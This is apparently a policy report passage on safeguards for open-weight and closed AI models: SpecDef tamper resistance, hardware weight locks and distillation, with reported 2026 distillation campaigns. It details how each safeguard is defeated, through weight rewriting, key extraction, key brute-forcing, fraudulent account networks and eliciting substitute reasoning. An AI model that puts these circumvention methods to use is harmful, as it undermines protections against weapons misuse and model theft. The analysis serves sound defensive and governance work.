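Imagine a model in which two stored numbers, $a$ and $b$, multiply an input $x$ to give the output $bax$. If the developer multiplies $a$ by 10,000 and divides $b$ by 10,000, every output stays the same. Training now behaves very differently. When the loss is $\tfrac12(bax-y)^2$, where $y$ is the right answer, its curvature in the direction of $b$ is

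$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial b^2}\,\tfrac12(bax-y)^2=a^2x^2$$

which has grown by a factor of 100 million. Curvature limits how large a step can be before training overshoots and the error explodes. In plain gradient descent, one learning rate applies to the whole model, so a rate low enough for $b$ leaves every other weight almost where it was.

Their algorithm, SpecDef, does this to a language model by picking a few layers, greatly enlarging the directions in which each one already stretches its input most, and inserting an extra layer that shrinks them back. Scores on general tests changed by a point at most, even when the directions were enlarged a billionfold. SpecDef runs once and needs far less computing than TAR, taking under 15 seconds for ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights.

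In the main experiment, Rosati and colleagues started with a Llama model from which another method had removed biosecurity knowledge. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the model's score on the WMDP biosecurity questions above 60% within 20 to 120 steps. With SpecDef at a multiplier of 10,000, every run broke down within about ten steps at all five learning rates they tried. Ten earlier defences, including TAR, each failed at one or more learning rates. Training algorithms that take account of curvature also failed to overcome SpecDef.

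### What the guarantee assumes

The theory behind SpecDef uses standard results on how fast training can converge. The more favourable one for an attacker is

$$k\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}}-1$$

where $k$ is the number of steps, $L$ is the limit on the curvature, $\theta_0$ is the released weights, $\theta_*$ is the weights the attacker wants, and $\epsilon$ is the error the attacker will accept. Multiplying $L$ by 100 multiplies the number of steps by ten.

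This formula assumes that the loss is smooth and that training begins in a bowl-shaped region around the goal. A second result doesn't need the bowl-shaped region but gives slower rates. Both results give a number of steps that is guaranteed to be enough. No method that uses only gradients can guarantee much faster training on every such problem, but a particular model might still learn faster, so a treaty could not use the formula as a minimum delay. The bound that connects the enlarged weights to the curvature also weakens when neighbouring layers are poorly aligned. Rosati and colleagues choose the layers and the multiplier by experiment.

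The assumption that matters most is that the attacker leaves the weights in the form in which the developer published them. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows about the method can rewrite the model so that it trains quickly again. To bring the largest stretching factor down from $M$ to its $k$-th root, the attacker needs a model about $k$ times as large. Because the root falls so quickly, a defender who raises the multiplier enormously adds only a little to the attacker's bill. They measured this on a model with 360 million weights, after applying SpecDef to every layer:

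- With a multiplier of 100,000, the attacker needed a model about four times as large as the protected one.
- With 1 million, it was about six times as large.
- With 10 million, it was about ten times as large, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

A tenfold increase in the cost of an attack would be a nuisance to a hobbyist, but an OC4 budget would still pay for 160 runs on a trillion-weight model at ten times the rough price assumed above for attacks on TAR. Rosati and colleagues agree, writing that such constraints "would not prevent state actors developing weapons". They recommend the method for settings without an adversary, for example to stop a company from accidentally weakening a model's refusals.

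They also argue that the limit applies to any defence that works by slowing convergence, because under their assumptions only the weight matrices can raise curvature without bound. This doesn't directly cover SEAM, whose attackers fail because the model stops working, but it does bear on SOPHON, which tries to trap a model at a bad point. Rosati and colleagues cite research suggesting that such traps are rare in deep networks, hard to find, and can be escaped with known training methods, which fits the late recoveries that Deng and colleagues recorded.

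### The cost to legitimate users

Much of a published model's value comes from others adapting it to their own uses. A clinic can fine-tune it on its letters, and a small firm on its manuals, without sending those documents to an outside company. A safeguard that blocks fine-tuning threatens this value, and the four methods differ greatly in how much of it they preserve.

SpecDef slows training on every kind of text, so it would prevent a clinic from fine-tuning the model as well as a weapons laboratory. The clinic could still put documents in the prompt, but it would lose the main advantage of an open model over a rented closed one. Applying SpecDef to every layer also more than doubled the size of the small test model, from 360 to 876 million weights, so everyone who runs such a model would need more memory and computation. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions will target particular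 subjects.

Henderson and colleagues preserved performance on one permitted task by training on it, and left the wider question of permitted fine-tuning to later work. Neither of SOPHON's two objectives covers permitted fine-tuning, since intactness refers only to performance on the model's original task.

SEAM has the best evidence. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the protected and unprotected models on four ordinary tasks and found little difference:

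| Task | Unprotected | SEAM |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether film reviews are positive | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| Sorting news by topic | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| School mathematics | 18.8% | 17.3% |
| Following general instructions | 40.4% | 43.7% |

They also fine-tuned the protected model on 2,000 requests that sound sensitive but are harmless, and its general ability held up. Before any attack, SEAM lowered the general ability of Llama-2-7B by about one point and that of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model from 61.5% to 55.2%. None of the four tasks is close to weapons science, so the results are more reassuring for the clinic than for a vaccine company whose training data resemble the restricted material.

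These methods work less well the more a restricted use resembles a permitted one. SEAM depends on $g_a$ and $g_b$ pointing in opposite directions. Fine-tuning on operation orders would move the weights in much the same direction as fine-tuning on a delivery firm's route plans, so these methods can't prevent a model from being turned into the general staff's planning tool, and neither could unlearning.

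### Which converters would notice

It is less clear whether these methods would stop the weapons laboratory. Its subject is narrow enough to block in principle, but every subject-specific method needs samples of the restricted material to train against. A developer would have to use public substitutes and hope that the protection extended to classified reports, which differ in style and vocabulary. SEAM's test on unseen categories suggests that some of the protection would extend, but the seen and unseen categories came from the same collection of questions and answers.

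It is also unclear whether these methods work on the open-weight models that a government would want, which have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Henderson and colleagues tested a miniature model, SOPHON's largest classifier had 54 million weights, and SEAM's largest model had 8 billion. SpecDef was tested on a model with 20 billion, but Rosati and colleagues measured the full cost of undoing it only on a model with fewer than a billion.

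Even a perfect method of this kind would only make the released model useless for the restricted task, so it could set a state back no further than not having the model at all. As with TAR, a state that can train a comparable model loses little, and the developer's own government loses nothing. Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who can pretrain a model or distil one from the protected model's outputs. The method would set back a state with a weapons programme but no large developer, provided that every publisher of a comparable model used the same protection. In the published tests, getting past the protection takes some extra computing and some failed runs, which such a state would face once for each new model.

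## Locking weights to authorised hardware

The safeguards covered so far all leave a government with readable weights, which it can copy, retrain and restore after a failed attempt. With a hardware lock, the developer would publish the weights in a form that runs properly only on authorised chips, so people could run the model without being able to read its weights.

A release locked to authorised hardware is no longer fully open. Users could still run the model on their own premises, but they could not study the weights. A clinic could fine-tune the model on its letters only if whoever controlled the lock allowed training on the authorised hardware.

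A lock covers uses that the other safeguards can't reach, such as the general staff's planning tool. It would stop the staff from fine-tuning the model on any subject, but not from putting old operation orders in the prompt. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a 2025 report for the British research funder ARIA, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues concede that misuse often depends on what people do with a result, which no chip can detect.

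### Encrypted weights and attestation

The most developed design relies on a protected area inside a processor, which engineers call a trusted execution environment. The rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read the memory there. *Amulet* (2025) describes how a developer could use such an area to release a model to people's own devices:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and publishes the encrypted file.
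2. The user's chip produces a signed record of the software running in its protected area. This step is called attestation.
3. The developer's server checks the record and, if it is satisfactory, sets up a secure channel that delivers the decryption key straight into the protected area.
4. The chip decrypts the weights there and runs the model.

The developer therefore holds the decryption key, but the check also depends on the chip's manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the signatures lead back to a master key, the manufacturer's "root of trust". The user can only send prompts and read answers.

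For large models, the protection also needs to cover graphics processors (GPUs). Nvidia's recent data-centre chips extend it to the GPU's memory and encrypt the connections between chips, so the weights stay protected while the model runs. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for rented models, protected mode on Nvidia's Hopper generation slows most language-model queries by less than 7%, and the slowdown approaches zero for larger models and longer texts.

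The design fails if someone extracts either the secret key the chip uses to sign its records, which could let an unprotected machine pass the developer's check, or the decrypted weights in the chip's memory. Current products don't claim to prevent this when the attacker owns the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, explains that protected areas are designed to withstand hostile software, not physical tampering. It adds that physical attacks still aren't trivial, which tempts people to rely on protected areas more than is justified.

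*From Models to Services* lists known weaknesses of protected areas, including attacks that infer secrets from a chip's physical behaviour as it works. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that someone with physical access to a GPU can recover readable weights from its memory even with protection switched on. For models running on other people's machines, it proposes scattering the weights across the memory in a disguised order, which makes them harder to recover but leaves them on the chip.

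### Keys from a chip's irregularities

Attackers can look for a stored key, so some designs avoid storing one. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips, and a circuit can turn these into a number unique to each chip. Engineers call such a circuit a physically unclonable function. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) notes that the number exists only while the circuit is measuring itself, which makes it harder to extract than a stored secret.

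*Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (Singh, Zahoor and colleagues, 2023) describes how to lock a model this way. The chip is a grid of memory cells that also does the model's arithmetic. Before release, the developer sends an electrical signal, called a challenge, through the grid and records the response, which becomes the encryption key. The user receives the encrypted weights and the challenge. The user's chip repeats the measurement, recreates the key and decrypts the weights. The key isn't stored on the chip, but the developer's server keeps a copy of the responses.

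In tests, each chip gave the same response every time, and responses from different chips differed by about 48%, close to the 50% expected of random numbers. The developer must measure each chip before locking a model to it, so this is closer to delivering a model to known customers than to publishing one. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the arithmetic on a grid of 16 by 16 cells, far smaller than a model with a trillion weights would need.

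The main weakness is in the last step, when the chip has to store the decrypted weights in its cells to use them. Someone able to measure the cells could read the weights. Keeping the weights encrypted until the moment of use helps, but it isn't always enough. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) reports an attack on a scheme that protected a small neural network with a 256-bit key. The attack shows that a long key does not make a scheme secure by itself, even though nobody can guess a key of that length by trying every possibility.

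### Soft and hard locks

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues looked for locks that need no special security circuits. They divide these into soft locks, which make a model slow or inaccurate on the wrong chip, and hard locks, which make it useless there.

Soft locks exploit differences in what chips do efficiently. Some chips run a model faster if many of its weights are zero, because they skip the zeros, and some have fast circuits for weights stored as small whole numbers. On other chips, the user can either imitate the missing feature in software, which is slow, or change the model's format. The lock is a round of fine-tuning that makes the second option ruin the model. For a lock based on zeros, the training minimises

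$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x,p_1),y\big)+\lambda\big(\epsilon-\mathcal{L}(f(x,p_2),y)\big)^2$$

Here $f(x,p)$ is the model's answer to input $x$ when a fraction $p$ of its weights are zero, and $y$ is the right answer. The first term keeps the error low at the authorised fraction $p_1$. The second term pushes the error at the unauthorised fraction $p_2$ towards a high target, $\epsilon$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. A locked image classifier scored 93% in its authorised form and 10%, no better than guessing, with half its weights set to zero.

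Clifford and colleagues also measured the slowdown for a user who imitates the missing feature. They timed how long the full OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, took to read a prompt on the same type of GPU, with and without the GPU's built-in support for the feature.

| Task | Lock based on | With chip support | Imitated in software | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix multiplication | Zeros | 0.43 ms | 1.14 ms | 2.65 times |
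| One matrix multiplication | Number format | 0.27 ms | 0.95 ms | 3.52 times |
| Reading a prompt | Zeros | 436 ms | 830 ms | 1.9 times |
| Reading a prompt | Number format | 584 ms | 1,098 ms | 1.9 times |

A government could make up for a model that runs at half speed by using twice as many chips. It might not have to, because a soft lock leaves the weights readable, so the government could try to remove the lock by retraining. When Clifford and colleagues retrained classifiers locked at half zeros, most of the accuracy returned after about five passes through the data. Locks set at a lower fraction of zeros held up better, and the retrained models never quite matched the accuracy of unlocked ones. Adding random noise to the weights, which takes much less computation than retraining, also undid some locks but barely affected others. Retraining to remove a lock can take about as much computation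 as fine-tuning the model for a task, which someone converting a model intends to do anyway.

Hard locks scramble the weights with a key that the authorised chip recreates each time it loads the model. There is no separate key to hand out, because the chip itself is the key. In the tests, a classifier that scored 95.4% fell to 10% when unscrambled with the wrong key. The protection depends on the measurement that produces the key:

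- *Timing.* The key is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to do a fixed sum. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. Going by the reported cost per guess, trying them all on the small test classifier would take at most about 33 days of processor time, though each guess would cost more on a large model.
- *Rounding errors.* Different types of GPU round numbers slightly differently, and the pattern of errors serves as the key. GPUs of the same type running the same software produce the same key.
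- *Start-up memory.* The state of a GPU's memory when it powers on differs from chip to chip, as in the designs that use physical irregularities. The key has more than 256 bits, so guessing is hopeless.

The first two measurements tie a model to a type of chip. A gaming card and a workstation card built around the same processor had identical timing keys. The lock therefore does not stop a government that owns one card of the right type from running the model as its developer intended. Clifford and colleagues exclude attackers with physical access to authorised hardware. They also write that none of their locks provides security alone and that each "could be circumvented by a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and appropriate access".

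### Weights built into the chip

Another approach is to sell the model as a chip with the weights built into its wiring, without publishing a weights file. According to *Ankhdjet* (2026), the company Taalas already sells such a chip, the HC1, which contains Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and putting in a different model means changing only two of the stencils used to print the chip's layers. These chips are designed for speed, since an ordinary processor has to fetch all the weights from memory for every token. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) claims that its design, which exists only on paper, would produce text 5,555 times as fast as Nvidia's H100. Building Llama-3.1-8B into a chip does not restrict access to it, since anyone can download the weights, but the same technique could be used for a model whose weights the developer never publishes.

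When a model's weights are built permanently into a chip, the buyer can run the model but cannot retrain it. This requires no key, so whoever makes and sells the chips has control. Inspectors could also count the chips, which they can't do with copies of a downloaded file.

The wiring contains the weights, however, and a laboratory with the right equipment can take a chip apart and study it. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), which proposes "One Model, One Chip", estimates that this would cost an attacker 25 times as much as extracting weights stored in software. This is the designers' own estimate, and the resulting figure depends on the cost of extraction from software. It would exceed the 10 million dollars that RAND allows an OC4 operation only if extraction from software cost more than 400,000 dollars.

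Commercial pressure also works against this kind of lock. *Exstill* (2026) describes a chip built for a single model as obsolete when the model changes, and proposes fixing only the model's structure in the chip and loading the weights separately. This makes the chip more useful, but the weights are again stored as a file. *BitROM* (2025) describes another compromise, adding a small amount of rewritable memory beside the fixed weights so that buyers can adapt the chip to different tasks. Some of these designs use the same low-compute fine-tuning method that trains a few extra numbers beside the original weights, so a weapons laboratory could adapt the chip in the same way.

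### Why a state is the hardest opponent

A hardware lock on a released model has to work on premises the attacker controls. A government can buy authorised chips and spend years opening them in its own laboratory, unobserved, and a failed attempt loses it only the chip. Once it has read the weights out of one chip, it has an ordinary file that it can copy freely, fine-tune on its own data and share with allies. The safeguards that the lock enforced no longer apply to that file.

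Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make this point by comparing different kinds of cheating. A state that wants to train a large model in breach of an agreement would have to compromise many chips. Extracting a model "may only require compromising one device". Their calculation for factory inspections illustrates the difference. If inspectors examine a random fraction $p$ of finished chips and an attacker has sabotaged $n$ of them, the chance that at least one sabotaged chip is among those examined is

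$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

Examining one chip in a thousand gives a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 sabotaged chips, but only a 0.1% chance of catching a single sabotaged chip. Aarne and Petrie also propose distributing finished chips at random, so that a saboteur might never receive the chip it had prepared. The saboteur could still attack an intact chip after delivery.

Some designs respond to tampering by wiping the chip's secrets. This helps if an attacker has few chips or a negligible chance of success on each. But if each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a failed attempt destroys the chip, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At $30,000 per chip, those attempts would cost $9 million, which is within an OC4 budget. Inspectors who counted chips regularly might notice that so many were missing, which is a reason to combine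 locks with inspections.

Experts don't think current chips are secure enough. MIRI, a US research institute that favours an international halt to advanced AI development, says in the *Summary* of its report on verifying AI agreements that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against states, and that their security measures "aren't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker" from extracting a chip's private key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that protection against tampering may need to be unusually reliable, since a state that cheated in secret could gain a large economic or military advantage.

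Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, accepts that nobody can make a chip tamper-proof against a state, and proposes chips that reveal tampering, as the seals of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do. This works well for chips that measure how much computation a country uses, because inspectors who find a broken seal can act before the country does much more. It works less well for protecting weights, because the state may already have them by the time an inspector finds the broken seal.

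A lock also authorises a chip without checking who owns it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US case in which a smuggling network moved restricted Nvidia GPUs worth at least $160 million between October 2024 and May 2025. A chip smuggled to a weapons laboratory would still pass an attestation check unless the check also covered its location.

### Who would hold the master keys

Even if no laboratory could break the lock, chip manufacturers would control it, because every attestation check ultimately relies on them. A few companies, mostly American, make the leading AI chips. Those companies, and the government that can give them orders, would decide which chips count as authorised. The companies might also be able to help that government read weights that no one else could.

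Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, and that only 30 countries host public cloud services with GPUs. Gomes argues that for most other countries, open-weight models are among the few realistic ways to get AI they can run themselves. A lock would bring back the dependence on foreign AI that these models had reduced.

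A state could refuse locked models by using a substitute, since the best open-weight models in the autumn of 2026 had no hardware locks. It could also develop its own chips, which would produce their own signatures and run unlocked models. Gomes points to DeepSeek's R1, a strong open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite severe limits on the chips it could buy. If locks pushed more governments towards unlocked models, the developers who publish them would become stronger.

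Petrie and colleagues suggest an arrangement that might persuade a state to accept the dependence. A leading country's developer could place a locked copy of its model on chips that the other state controls, giving that state private access that nobody could later withdraw. The state could ask the model anything but not alter it, copy it elsewhere or remove its safeguards. However, they also suggest that the chips might require a security update every few months and stop working without one. Whoever signed the updates could then cut off the access, so the guarantee of access would hold only if several states had to approve each update, or if the chips had some permitted uses that no update could remove.

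With every other safeguard, the developer's own government can ask for the unprotected original. The arrangement could also address this weakness. If a company trained a model entirely on locked chips that encrypted the weights before releasing them, it would have no readable copy to hand over. This works only if the government cannot break or secretly control chips made in its own country. The arrangement also would not prevent someone from training a new model on the locked model's answers.

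### Hardware that rivals could both trust

Petrie and colleagues propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor. All data entering or leaving the chip must pass through this "guarantee processor". It encrypts weights on the way out, possibly so that only certain other devices can decrypt them, and can block computations that break agreed rules. If the enclosure detects tampering, it erases the secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently. The designs would be public so that any government could examine them.

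Publication alone might not reassure a suspicious government. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards, and they think hidden flaws would be even harder to find in physical defences. They describe three ways for rivals to reach a design they could both accept:

- *Review an existing design.* Experts from each side would question every choice. This would be quickest, but commercial chips have usually had less rigorous security testing than a treaty would need.
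- *Design a new one together.* Each side would have to justify its choices to the other as they went. Aarne and Petrie think this may be necessary for the enclosure, because engineers can't prove its security mathematically as they can for some software.
- *Use parts from both sides.* Every output would go through two processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if they disagreed. The blocs could also nest their enclosures one inside the other.

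Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want enclosures that the other could not open. Aarne and Petrie reject this arrangement for the processor, because a hidden flaw could let one bloc switch off the other's chips. Any of these approaches would also need staff from several countries in the factories, independent testing and a register of chips. States that make their own chips could still leave the agreement gradually by producing chips without the device.

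None of this is ready. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect the physical security and the checking methods to take several years. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most, including on-chip enforcement of rules, were the least mature. He cites an estimate that on-chip counting of computation would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. On that estimate, a project begun in early 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035.

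Locking weights could come sooner, because encryption and attestation are already on sale. It still needs an enclosure that a state can't open and a signing system that doesn't depend on one company. *From Models to Services* notes that even commercial customers still need a way to verify attestations across different manufacturers. Ansari warns that hardware rules are practical only while a few companies make the advanced chips, and that this period may end around the time the mechanisms are ready.

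## Distillation as a way around protected weights

Distillation trains a new model, called the student, to imitate the answers of an existing model, called the teacher. It needs only the teacher's answers, which even a perfect hardware lock has to let users read. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for sale. In testimony to the US Senate's judiciary committee, Toner (2026) cites a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean for the method.

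### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, the teacher's probabilities take the place of the real next token that pretraining uses as its target. If $Q$ is the set of prompts the copier chooses, the student's training makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{prob}}=\sum_{x\in Q}\sum_{j}p_T(j\mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_T(j\mid x)}{p_S(j\mid x)}$$

Here $p_T(j\mid x)$ is the probability the teacher gives to token $j$ after text $x$, and $p_S(j\mid x)$ is the student's. The sum is zero when the two agree everywhere. A copier who can see only the teacher's written answers uses a simpler loss, in which $y_x$ is the token the teacher wrote:

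$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}}=-\sum_{x\in Q}\ln p_S(y_x\mid x)$$

Suppose the text so far is "The lorry drove to the". The teacher gives "depot" 60%, "warehouse" 30% and "border" 10%, while the student gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. The first loss is $0.6\ln 3+0.3\ln 1+0.1\ln 0.2\approx 0.50$. If training moves the student to 50%, 30% and 20%, this loss falls to about 0.04.

If the copier sees only that the teacher wrote "depot", the second loss is $-\ln 0.2\approx 1.61$. Training will push the student towards "depot", but that one word doesn't show that the teacher gives "warehouse" three times the probability of "border". The copier could estimate these probabilities by repeating the question, but after 100 answers the estimate for "warehouse" would still typically be off by about 4.6 percentage points. Written answers therefore carry less information per question, but they still work as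 training data.

### What passes to the student and what doesn't

Both formulas depend on the teacher only through its outputs on the chosen prompts, so two teachers that answer those prompts identically will produce the same student, even if their weights differ. Any safeguard that protects the weights without changing the answers therefore has no effect on the student. Such safeguards include encryption, the traps that SOPHON sets for anyone who retrains a model, and SpecDef's rescaled layers. The copier can fine-tune the student like any other model.

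A student model learns from the teacher's answers, so it cannot gain from the teacher any knowledge the teacher lacks. It also does not pick up knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but does not appear in its answers, so distilling a model after unlearning can make the unlearning last longer. If the developer filtered weapons biology out of the teacher's pretraining data, a student that copies the teacher has the same gap.

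A model that refuses a question may know the answer, but someone distilling the model gets only the refusal. They can copy the withheld knowledge only to the extent that they get past the refusals. The new model need not learn to refuse, because the person distilling chooses the prompts and can leave out the ones that trigger refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes illicitly distilled models as unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

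A weapons laboratory that distilled a student model would still need its own archive, but a general staff could get everything its planning tool needs from ordinary answers about routes, loads and schedules.

### A released model that resists tampering

A government that wants to distil a tamper-resistant open-weight model needs the downloaded file, computers to run it on, and a student model to train. It can see the model's full output probabilities, and nobody outside can see its prompts. Producing the training text is cheap. Sixteen million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 32 billion tokens, would cost under $160,000 at RAND's estimate for running a trained model, though the largest models might cost more.

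Most of the computation in distillation goes into training the student. Training one from random weights takes roughly as much computation as pretraining a model of the same size, so the copier would save little. Starting from another open-weight model that has no tamper resistance takes far less. But a government that has such a model could simply convert that model to weapons use, so distillation is worthwhile only if the protected teacher is clearly better. Tamper resistance on a single release therefore deprives a state of, at most, the difference in quality between that release and the best substitute model, and distillation recovers part of that difference.

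### A model locked to hardware

A laboratory that distils a locked model needs authorised chips that work as the developer intended. It uses the model as a customer would, so it does not have to open the enclosure, extract a key or risk destroying a chip. A machine that produces 1,000 tokens a second would take about a year to write 32 billion tokens, and twelve machines would take about a month. The student model trained on those tokens can run on any hardware.

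Gomes treats model extraction and distillation as one threat and proposes protected areas in chips as the hardware defense against both. These areas do not protect against distillation, which uses only the outputs that are meant to leave them.

Distillation also makes a lock that forbids fine-tuning less of an obstacle. A general staff could put its old operation orders in the locked model's prompt, save the answers, and train an unlocked student model on them.

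### A closed model behind an online service

Distillation doesn't require access to the model's weights, so it works even when the company hasn't published them. The copier needs accounts, money and a way to avoid detection. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that *Fortune* put the price of Anthropic's Fable model at $50 per million output tokens. At that price, 32 billion tokens would cost $1.6 million, a fiftieth of the reported cost of pretraining GPT-4 and well within an OC4 budget.

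Useful projects can be much smaller. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If each example had 2,000 tokens, the full set would have about 21 million. O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens to pretrain a model a tenth the size.

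The comparison makes distillation look better than it is, because Qwen2.5-72B was already a capable model that someone had paid to pretrain. Reuters adds that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Anthropic also argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. A state without the computers for a large pretraining run would probably end up with a smaller student model that is good at selected tasks, which could be enough for a planning tool.

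### The allegations of 2026

According to Just Security, OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions and collected its models' outputs. On 23 February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

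*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba in June of the largest known distillation campaign. Figures followed on 10 September, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports more than 151 million exchanges between May and July from over 3,500 accounts, peaking at nearly three million a day. Exame adds that Anthropic linked the accounts by a fixed prompt they shared for drawing out Claude's reasoning, and that it attributed more than 12 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that only one of the distillation cases involved its strongest class of models.

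Anthropic says that Moonshot silently passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and showed them Claude's replies. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that one of these questions, a request for an analysis of closed-circuit television surveillance, had links to the People's Liberation Army. If so, a military user reached a closed American model through a Chinese chatbot, perhaps without knowing it.

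In July the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips. Hours later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. In September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and says the Chinese government was probably aware. It calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

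OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and had linked a core group of them to Moonshot. Later that autumn, *The Information* reported, citing anonymous sources, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated V4.1-Flash, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

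#### The evidence and the replies

Anthropic said in its February post that it matched internet addresses, request metadata, payment methods and timing, and in two cases traced requests to particular staff. It also said that other companies saw the same actors on their own systems. It published an approximation of one prompt but no logs or account records, so outsiders have to trust its claims. Anthropic also used the episode to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

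The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. The mistake does not refute the main accusation, but it would weaken the document as proof against another state. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, and OpenAI published that model's weights, so copying it would not have required access to anyone else's servers.

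China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations on 9 September. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a spokesperson called them groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures. Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation. According to Reuters, Chinese officials said in private talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting where copying amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

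The best public evidence that distillation happens comes from the Chinese papers in the Reuters review, which describe it openly and show that it is common. They don't show that covert campaigns took place, or how much such campaigns contributed to the leading Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, stresses the motive, a large and growing deficit in computing power that export controls have caused in China.

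### What a service provider can do

*Limits on access.* Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but resellers get round this with large networks of accounts. In February, Anthropic described a network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic closed. Stricter identity checks can shut out every user. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that in June the US Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person to use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide.

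*Detection.* Toner told the Senate that the leading companies monitor for misuse with mixed success and must balance this against easy access to their products. Since then, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) has reported the largest measured effect, a drop of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. By the company's own count, its safeguards flagged fewer than 0.1% of honest requests, according to the Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. IBTimes UK reports that the company also banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting.

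Banning accounts quickly can make copying a model much harder. At the peak of the alleged Alibaba campaign, each account averaged roughly 860 exchanges a day. If every account were banned after two hours at that rate, each would yield about 70 exchanges, and collecting 151 million would take some two million accounts.

Still, the estimate is Anthropic's own, and the company calls the evidence early and can count only the copying it recognises. Even a 99% cut applied to the Alibaba campaign would have left 1.5 million exchanges, 300 times as many answers as the Shanghai researchers selected. Anthropic's restrictions also pushed the Chinese companies towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser, according to sources who spoke to *The Information*.

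*Withheld probabilities and reasoning.* As the lorry example shows, a copier who sees only text, without the model's probabilities, needs more questions to learn the same thing. Companies now worry more about the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because it shows the student model each step as well as the result. Anthropic's new defences are mainly meant to protect these transcripts. But in February Anthropic described how DeepSeek got Claude to write out plausible reasoning for answers it had already given, so a copier can get a useful substitute even when a company hides the original transcript. Copiers can also still see the final answers, since customers pay for them.

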